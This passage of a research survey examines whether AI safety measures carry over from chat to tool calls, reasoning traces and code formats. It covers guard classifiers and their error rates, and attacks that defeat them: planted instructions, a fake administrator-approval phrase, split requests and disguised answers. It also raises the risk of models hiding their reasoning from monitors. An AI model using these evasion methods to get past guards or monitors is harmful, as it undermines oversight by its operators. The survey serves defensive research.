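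The main evaluation covers only tool tasks, so it doesn't show whether the trained models became safer or less safe in ordinary chat. ToolSafety, a 2025 dataset by Xie and colleagues that Nawal and colleagues cite, supplies safety-training examples for direct, indirect and multi-step harm through tools, but a dataset cannot by itself show whether the protection extends to other channels. Nawal and colleagues recommend comparing training on refusals, on calls and on both, with equal amounts of data, which would show how much of the benefit depends on examples with tools.

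Some newer methods directly train the decision to act or refuse. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains models to plan, check the plan for safety, and then act or refuse. Refusal is available at each step, which could help an agent that discovers the harm only partway through a task. In tests on three model families and on kinds of task absent from the training, the method cut harmful behaviour by up to 50%, raised refusals of harmful tasks under injection attacks by more than 20%, and preserved or improved harmless tool use. The 50% figure is the best case, so the typical reduction was smaller.

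Another approach scores each channel separately. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes RUBAS, a method by Loye and colleagues that judges a whole run on the safety of the tool choice, the arguments and the reply, and on helpfulness. A model trained this way gets no credit for apologising after a forbidden call. It also couldn't score well by moving the harm from a call into the reply, if the judges recognise harm in both.

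### Circuit breakers and harm that looks the same everywhere

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argued that refusal training leaves a model able to produce harmful content if an attack gets past the refusal. Its method, circuit breaking, instead trains the model to disrupt the internal states that produce harmful output. If these states are similar however the attacker elicits the content, one round of training should protect against many attacks, and perhaps across tool calls and structured output as well as text.

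The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\!\big(0, \cos(h, h')\big) + c_r \lVert g - g' \rVert_2$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the internal states of the original and the new model on harmful text, and $g$ and $g'$ are their states on harmless text. The first term is largest when the two models respond to harmful text in the same way and reaches zero once their states are unrelated. The second penalises any change on harmless text. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the first term and ends with the two weighted equally.

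The harmful examples used to train Llama 3 8B mostly left out the user's request and kept the harmful answer. With the request included, the model would have refused, and the training would have disrupted its refusals instead of its harmful states. The share of harmful text replies fell from 38.1% to 3.8% averaged over plain requests and nine attacks, and from 84.9% to 3.3% under prefilling.

Zou and colleagues then tested 100 requests for harmful actions through function calls. Even when they forced the model to begin its response with a function name, circuit breakers cut compliance by more than 80%, and performance on a standard function-calling test held up. They had added function-call examples to the training data for this experiment, so the result shows that the method works in both channels when it trains on both, but not that training on text alone would have been enough.

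In another experiment, they trained separate models on six categories of harm and found that protection depended heavily on how close the training category was to the tested one. If harmful states differ that much between cybercrime and harassment, they may also differ between a paragraph and a function argument, which is a reason to doubt that training on text refusals protects tool use. Circuit breakers also helped much less when an attacker combined an enforced output format with a hostile prompt.

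A further limit, which matters more for agents, is that Zou and colleagues aim the method at content that a model should never produce. A prohibited tool call may contain no such content. For example, a clerk who isn't authorised to see a patient's record and a nurse who is may prompt identical lookups. Disrupting the model's internal state behind the clerk's call would risk disrupting the nurse's as well, unless that state also reflects who is asking.

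### Reasoning that gives away what the answer withholds

Training on answers can also miss the reasoning trace, which users may see, the provider may log, and some interfaces return to the model in the next turn. A secret in the trace can therefore leak even if the answer withholds it.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested this with made-up personal records. Each system prompt described a service, such as a hospital's patient portal, and contained three people's records with an instruction to disclose each one only to its owner. The logged-in user then asked for somebody else's details. Plain requests worked on the Swiss model Apertus 8B 26% of the time, while requests that gave a wrong social security number and asked the model to correct it worked 96% of the time.

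The study ran the models with their reasoning mode off and on, and counted a record as exposed if an identifying detail appeared in either the reasoning or the answer. Judged by its answers alone, Qwen3 8B leaked less with reasoning on, in 42% of replies compared with 55%. But 65% of its replies with reasoning on exposed a record in the reasoning or the answer, so 23% of replies exposed one only in the reasoning. In Apertus 8B, turning reasoning on raised leaks in answers from 69% to 79%, and total exposure rose to 87%.

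Across the four model families with a reasoning mode, between 3% and 49% of complete replies leaked a record in the reasoning but not in the answer. The rate was lowest for Gemma 4 31B and highest for Olmo 3.1 32B, which rarely leaked records in its answers. Leaks in the reasoning are therefore not inevitable. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

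A model can also repeat protected information that leaked into its earlier reasoning. Otroshi Shahreza removed the protected record after the first turn, left the earlier reasoning in the history, and asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations.

A refusal can itself reveal private information. When asked whether another person had a mental health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with reasoning on refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not. For most of the others, it answered "no". If half of the people in the records have a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that a given person has one from 50% to 75%. The model checked the record before deciding whether to refuse, so its refusal depended on the information it was withholding. A filter that looks for identifying details would not have detected this leak,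 because the refusals contained none.

Earlier papers also found that models expose private information in their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a protected password in its answers but often did in its reasoning summaries. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), researchers told models to use placeholders for private details while reasoning, but the models still used at least one real detail between 19% and 78% of the time. Forcing them to keep the details out made them noticeably less useful.

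The evidence on harmful content is thinner than the evidence on secrets. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,000 sets of a prompt, a reasoning trace and an answer, and found that 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe. A trace and its answer can still differ. In one example, Qwen3 8B refused to help someone get around a drug test after working out detailed ways to do it in its reasoning. An answer can also be unsafe when its trace is safe, and the two kinds of mismatch could cancel out in the totals. Two of the four models were versions with their refusals removed, so the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary models write harmful traces.

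Developers could train the reasoning directly. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a model half a point if its reasoning identifies every important risk in a request and half a point if the reasoning contains nothing harmful, such as specific materials or steps. These two goals conflict, because a model has to think about a danger to identify it. A reward like this might also teach a model to leave its real considerations out of its written reasoning, which would make that reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

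## Whether guards work on outputs they were not built for

Developers can add a guard to a model without retraining the model, so the guard doesn't depend on which channels the model's safety training covered. But the guard must receive a channel's content and recognise harm in it, and most guards were built for chat. Wu and colleagues point out in *TRACE* that existing guard benchmarks cover prompts and final responses but not reasoning traces.

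### What a guard receives and how it errs

A content classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, checks whether a prompt or reply falls into one of a list of harmful categories. A tool-call guard checks whether the application should run a call that an agent proposes, often using the user's request, the earlier steps and the tool descriptions. A fixed rule is ordinary code that compares a call's fields with a limit or a permission, like the rules in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment.

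Every guard can make two kinds of mistake. The miss rate is the share of violations that a guard lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted outputs that it stops. Most classifiers produce a score and block outputs that score above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Because a guard that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, neither rate means much without the other.

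Modest error rates add up when an agent makes many calls. If a guard misses 15% of violations and wrongly blocks 9% of permitted calls, a legitimate task that takes ten calls has only a 39% chance ($0.91^{10}$) of finishing without a false block. An attacker who makes ten attempts has an 80% chance of getting at least one past the guard. Both figures are rough because they assume that errors are independent, and in practice a guard tends to give the same verdict on the same call.

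Violations are also usually rare. If 10 calls in 1,000 are violations, this guard blocks eight or nine of them along with 89 permitted calls, so about ten in every eleven calls it blocks are permitted.

### Llama Guard 3 on a different kind of violation

The 15% and 9% are Llama Guard 3's actual error rates in a test by Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*. Llama Guard flagged 85% of the violations among 60 tool calls that Ray had selected and labelled. Ray also tested Llama Guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent. It flagged 54% of the attackers' goals, with a false-block rate of 10%. Llama Guard gives only a verdict of safe or unsafe, so there was no threshold to adjust.

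Ray concludes that a list of harmful content transfers only partly to violations of an agent's policies, and cites this as support for the finding in *Mind the GAP* that safety in text does not transfer to tool calls. But the AgentDojo items in this test were 97 user requests and 35 attacker goals, all written as plain instructions rather than tool calls. Llama Guard therefore did better on calls than on text, and the drop from 85% to 54% comes from a change in the kind of violation. An instruction to forward somebody's email may contain nothing that a classifier of harmful content would recognise. With only 35 goals, each one accounts for nearly three percentage points.

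The drop fits a more general argument in the same paper. Let $I$ be the information a guard receives. For any miss rate $\beta$ that an operator will accept, there is a lowest possible false-block rate:

$$\min \; P(\text{block} \mid \text{permitted}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{allow} \mid \text{violation}) \le \beta$$

The minimum is taken over every rule that uses only $I$, so adding a second model or a wrapper cannot do better without new information. The minimum depends on how much violations and permitted calls overlap in what the guard receives. A guard that receives only the lookup has to treat the clerk and the nurse the same way. Ray argues that calling a program a guard guarantees nothing beyond its ability to separate the violations that matter to its operator.

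Ray tested the role of context with 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair were identical, and so was the surrounding text, except that the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A guard that receives only the call can do no better than chance. With the context included, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model gave equal scores in all 123. So a guard needs the relevant information and enough ability to use it.

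Guaranteeing a low miss rate can also make a guard block many harmless requests. Ray calibrated 23 guards on AgentDojo's instructions, choosing thresholds meant to keep misses below a target. With a 5% target, there were too few examples of violations to support any threshold, and all 23 guards blocked everything. With a 10% target, Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

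### Rules that need no judgement

Some policies don't need a classifier. Ray's example is an assistant that can send email and transfer money. Code can enforce a daily spending limit for each recipient exactly, if it has a reliable clock and a record of earlier transfers. It can also enforce a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. It cannot exactly enforce a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved people, because somebody or something has to decide whether a message contains personal data.

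Ray proves that a gate deciding on each action before it happens can exactly enforce a policy only if every violation becomes certain at a definite step, and the gate can recognise that step from the record so far. The policy "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" fails this test, because the payment has already gone through and the confirmation could always still come. A limit on the running total passes the test and would catch the split payments that Yu and colleagues observed.

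Fixed rules also resist attacks on the text that a guard reads. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had approved the action, eight of eleven guard models missed significantly more violations at a fixed threshold. Gemma 2 9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The two Claude models in the test missed fewer violations, but the differences were not statistically significant. The phrase does not affect a spending limit, because the code checks the amount and the recipient, not the phrase.

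### Guards built for tool calls

Where a policy needs judgement, developers can train a guard on tool calls. TS-Guard, from *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), receives the user's request, the earlier steps, the tool descriptions and the agent's proposed call. It writes a short analysis and then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to planted instructions, and whether the call is safe. Training rewarded it for each correct judgement.

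The researchers labelled individual steps from agent runs on three benchmarks. In AgentHarm, the user openly asks for something harmful. Agent Security Bench includes harmful tools and planted instructions. The table shows the share of unsafe steps that each guard caught, counting steps labelled "controversial" as unsafe. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and catch rates that Mou and colleagues report.

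| Guard | AgentHarm, caught | Agent Security Bench, caught | AgentDojo, caught | AgentDojo, false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 15% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| ShieldAgent | 96% | 52% | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 60% | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard | 97% | 94% | 89% | 7% |

The two content classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, transferred well to tool calls when the user's request was openly harmful, because they could recognise the harm in the request's ordinary language. They caught very little when the request was innocent and the harm came from a planted instruction or a tool's description. GPT-4o and ShieldAgent, a guard for agents, instead blocked more than half of the permitted steps on AgentDojo. Mou and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a planted instruction in the history made these guards more likely to block any step that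 followed.

In the AgentDojo test here, which used steps with actual tool calls, Llama Guard caught 22% of the unsafe steps. It caught 54% of the attackers' goals when Ray presented them as instructions. The same kind of harm may be harder for a content classifier to detect in a tool call than in a sentence, but the two tests used different items and prompts, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

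TS-Guard's result on AgentDojo is the best evidence that a guard trained on tool calls can handle new ones, because none of its training data came from AgentDojo. Some of its training steps came from other parts of Agent Security Bench, so its 94% there is less impressive. On AgentHarm, its accuracy implies that it also blocked about 46% of the steps labelled safe. This is less harmful than it would be elsewhere, because stopping a harmless step in a malicious task does not affect legitimate users.

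False blocks can also change what an agent does next, which error rates measured on recorded calls cannot capture. Ray had a 3-billion-parameter guard screen every call made by a small agent over 949 AgentDojo runs. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the guard blocked 78% of calls, and the share of users' tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. In the suite of office tasks, no attack succeeded even without the guard, yet task completion fell from 26% to 16%. In a smaller repeat, five attacks succeeded only with the guard on, because a blocked call led the agent to act differently.

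Mou and colleagues tried to make blocks less disruptive. When TS-Guard flags a call, their system passes the guard's analysis back to the agent instead of ending the task, so the agent can choose a different step. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 56% without a guard and about 1% with TS-Guard, whether a flag ended the task or returned feedback. The agent completed 27% of its users' tasks without a guard, 21% when a flag ended the task, and 43% when it received feedback. For a smaller agent facing planted instructions, feedback with the full analysis cut the attack success rate from 87% to 7%, while a bare safety rating cut it only to 26%.

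Feedback does not make up for a poor guard. When ShieldAgent replaced TS-Guard, GPT-4o completed 25% of its users' tasks, slightly fewer than with no guard.

### Skill with structured data

Tool calls differ from chat messages in form as well as subject. A guard has to parse function descriptions, nested fields and tool results before it can assess a call. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 records of agents at work. They started with successful runs and used a program to insert one specific fault into each, so they knew exactly which step was wrong.

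The specialised guards with open weights mostly missed the faults, while many general-purpose models flagged almost everything. Without a description of the risks, Llama Guard 3 flagged 19% of the faulty records and 2% of the clean ones. Qwen3 1.7B, a small general-purpose model, flagged 99% of the faulty records and every clean one. Both results are close to useless for an operator.

Llama Guard's results by category support Ray's argument about what a guard can tell apart. It caught every case in which an agent passed a user's personal details to a tool that did not need them, but it caught 35% of secret-key leaks and no leaks of internal data. When the researchers gave it a description of the risks, it caught 82% of the secret-key leaks but only 1% of the internal data leaks.

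Chen and colleagues then compared the models' accuracy on *TraceSafe* with their results on other benchmarks. Accuracy correlated strongly with the ability to spot errors in text written from structured records (0.80), less strongly with coding skill (0.63), and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks (0.05). They conclude that a guard has to parse the record before it can reason about intent, and that weak parsing is the main limit on guards' performance.

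A simpler reason to expect much of this correlation is that seven of the twelve kinds of fault are operational errors, such as an invented argument value, a missing data type or a function description that contradicts the function's name. Finding them depends largely on how well a model reads structured data, whatever its safety training. The correlation is weaker evidence about whether skill with structured data helps a guard catch a leaked password or a planted instruction.

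Offering more specific answer options sometimes helped. When Qwen3 14B chose between "benign" and four broad types of risk, rather than between "safe" and "unsafe", it flagged 16% of clean records instead of 86% and still caught 83% of the faulty ones. Other Qwen3 models improved similarly, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini still flagged more than half of the clean records.

### The same action in JSON, Python and shell

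Chen and colleagues compared different models on records in one format. To learn whether the format itself affects a guard, researchers have to keep the action the same and change only how the agent writes it. The question matters because coding agents often have only one or two general tools, which run whatever code they write. A hotel booking that would be a JSON call with named fields in one system is a line of Python in another and a shell command in a third.

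Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, tested this on steps that Mou and colleagues had labelled, 1,220 from AgentDojo and 718 from AgentHarm. A program rewrote each proposed call as Python and as a shell command, and a parser converted each version back to check that the tool and arguments were identical. The user's request, the history and the correct label stayed the same, so any change in a guard's verdict comes from the format of the call.

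Guards sometimes change their verdicts when nothing relevant in the input has changed, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested two placebos. One only added a trailing space. The other added the code-running tool to the list of tools but left the call in JSON. They counted only the verdict changes beyond those the placebos produced.

They tested eleven guards, one of which was a second copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash that did not receive the user's request. The table shows the other ten guards' false-block rates on AgentDojo for JSON calls, and how many percentage points each rate moved in the other two formats.

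| Guard | False blocks, JSON | Change in Python | Change in shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Specialised for agents* | | | |
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| *General-purpose models* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 |
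| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The general-purpose models gave nearly the same verdicts across formats. Gemini changed no verdicts on AgentDojo in either format, and its largest shift overall was a 3.4-point rise in false blocks for shell commands on AgentHarm. Although their verdicts were stable, Qwen and Nemotron wrongly blocked about a third of permitted actions in every format.

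Four of the five specialised guards changed many of their verdicts when given shell commands, almost entirely towards blocking too much. TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of AgentDojo's 868 permitted steps and newly missed 3 of its 352 unsafe ones. Safiron newly blocked 411 and newly missed 3. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent newly blocked 259 and 268 respectively, and neither missed any new unsafe steps. TS-Guard also caught more unsafe steps overall, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unsafe and on permitted steps, fell from 90% to 83%.

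So an attacker would gain nothing against these guards by having an agent write its calls as shell commands. The operator is harmed instead, because their coding agent can't get ordinary work done. They will probably raise the threshold or switch the guard off, and either change lets more real violations through. Shell commands raised TS-Guard's false-block rate by 38 points even on Agent Security Bench, which supplied much of TS-Guard's training data.

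The fifth specialised guard, StepGuard, shows that a small guard trained on JSON can hold steady. It comes from the same research group as TS-Guard and has 4 billion parameters, about half as many as TS-Guard. Its training examples paired different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to look at what an action does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger do not draw that conclusion, because five specialised guards are too few to tell which property made the difference. StepGuard also received each call as a record of the tool and its arguments, but so did AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron, which did not hold steady.

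AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron were designed to assess whole runs or plans, not single steps, and they did badly even on the original JSON. Their results are good evidence that changing the format changes their verdicts, but not of how accurate they would be in their intended use. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran each test only once and used a single plain style for each format.

Guards' decisions also depend on how the agent explains its actions. Agents in this benchmark write a short thought before each call, and deleting it changed many guards' verdicts. Without the thought, AgentDoG blocked 12 percentage points more of the permitted actions on AgentDojo. Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 3 points fewer, because the thought often repeated the planted instruction. On AgentHarm, deleting the thought made Gemini catch 4 points fewer of the unsafe steps when it couldn't see the user's request,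 but did not reduce its catch rate when it could. Without the request, Gemini inferred a call's purpose from the agent's own account, which is weak evidence if the agent has been deceived or is misbehaving.

### Judging a standard form of the action

The obvious remedy is to convert every action into one standard form before the guard assesses it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger do this with a parser of about forty lines, which turns each Python or shell version back into the original JSON call. The guard then receives its usual input and gives its usual verdict, which removes the entire shift of 21 to 47 points.

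It necessarily disappears, because a program wrote the Python and shell versions in a form that the program could reverse. Code that agents write for themselves may call several tools, build its arguments from earlier results, loop over a list of recipients or download another script and run it, so there may be no single JSON call that does the same thing. A guard is supposed to decide before anything runs, but no parser can work out in general what a program will do without running it.

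An application can close some of this gap by checking each function call as it happens, when the recipient and the amount are known. This requires an environment where the agent's code can reach a company's systems only through a fixed set of functions, with every other route, such as direct network access, blocked. A script that loops over fifty customers would then reach the guard as fifty separate requests. But the guard would check only one call at a time, which is the weakness that attackers exploit when they split a task into harmless-looking steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not test this arrangement.

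Converting tool calls to a standard form also doesn't help a guard that can't judge calls in that form. Llama Guard 3 received AgentDojo's calls in ordinary JSON and still missed 78% of the unsafe ones.

### Classifiers that read both sides of an exchange

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the most heavily tested guards for prohibited text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced them. They are trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed, such as help with college chemistry, and what is not, such as help with making chemical weapons. One classifier checked the user's messages and another checked the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless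 requests by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways past these guards that further testing found. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful question across harmless-looking material, such as the functions in a piece of software, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavourings". A classifier that reads only the reply can recognise some disguises, such as Base64, but misses those that rely on a code set up in the prompt.

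Disguises like these also make a model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of questions correctly on a hard science test, but 32% and 49% under two such attacks. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find versions that reduce capability less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then the reply in batches as the model writes it. A question scattered in pieces across the prompt can often be detected once the model starts putting it back together, and a code word is easier to spot next to its definition. This addresses the weakness that guards showed when they read only the prompt or only the reply.

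People hired to break the system looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The older pair of classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. The rate per attempt fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four failures, so two or fewer would not be surprising. The one method that defeated the exchange classifier on all eight questions took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four that defeated the older system, which is a better sign of improvement.

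The latest version also uses much less compute. A probe, which is a simple classifier run on the model's internal activations, screens every exchange with almost no added compute. It passes about 5.5% of them to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate model. The system ran in the background on a month of live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged 0.05% of requests, which it would have refused if it had been active. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious failure and no method that worked on all eight questions.

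The 0.05% rate is far below any of the false-block rates for tool calls. The comparison is a little unfair to the other guards, because nearly all live traffic has nothing to do with weapons, while the tool benchmarks consist largely of borderline cases. But the method works partly because the classifiers look for only one kind of content, which is dangerous whoever asks for it.

The main experiments measure detailed written answers, and none of them tests tool calls or enforced output formats separately. Whether the protection extends to those channels depends on the kind of harm. Instructions for making a nerve agent are the same text in an email argument or a JSON field as in a chat reply, so an exchange classifier that receives those fields has a fair chance of catching them. If it also receives the output format, it might do better than the guards Zhang and colleagues tried against requests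 split between a prompt and an output format, because those guards read only the inputs and this one would also read the output as the model writes it. A list of dangerous subjects does not help detect a clerk's unauthorised lookup of a patient.

The probe depends on the model's activations, which tools change. In the KU Leuven group's experiments, a harm direction built from chat requests still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, though somewhat less well. That suggests a probe trained on chat would lose some accuracy on tool calls but not most of it. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of a much larger model, so this result may not carry over to it. A threshold set for chat traffic could also be wrong for tool calls, even if the probe ranks requests about as well.
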